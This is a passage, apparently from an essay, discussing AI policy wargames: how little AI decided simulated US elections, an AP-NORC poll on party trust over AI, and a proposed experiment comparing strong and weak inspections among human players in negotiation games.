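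Voters may also have less influence than the polls suggest. AI was the deciding issue in the American presidential election in only a few of the games, and only near the end. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and neither party had a clear advantage among the rest. A politician who proposed a slowdown would therefore have many sympathetic voters but little assurance that they would vote on that issue.

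Researchers could learn more by running the same game many times, with strong inspections in half the sessions and weak ones in the other half, preferably with Chinese players on the Chinese teams. If strong inspections made players sign earlier and cheat less, that would give negotiators a better reason to pay for them than any of these polls can.
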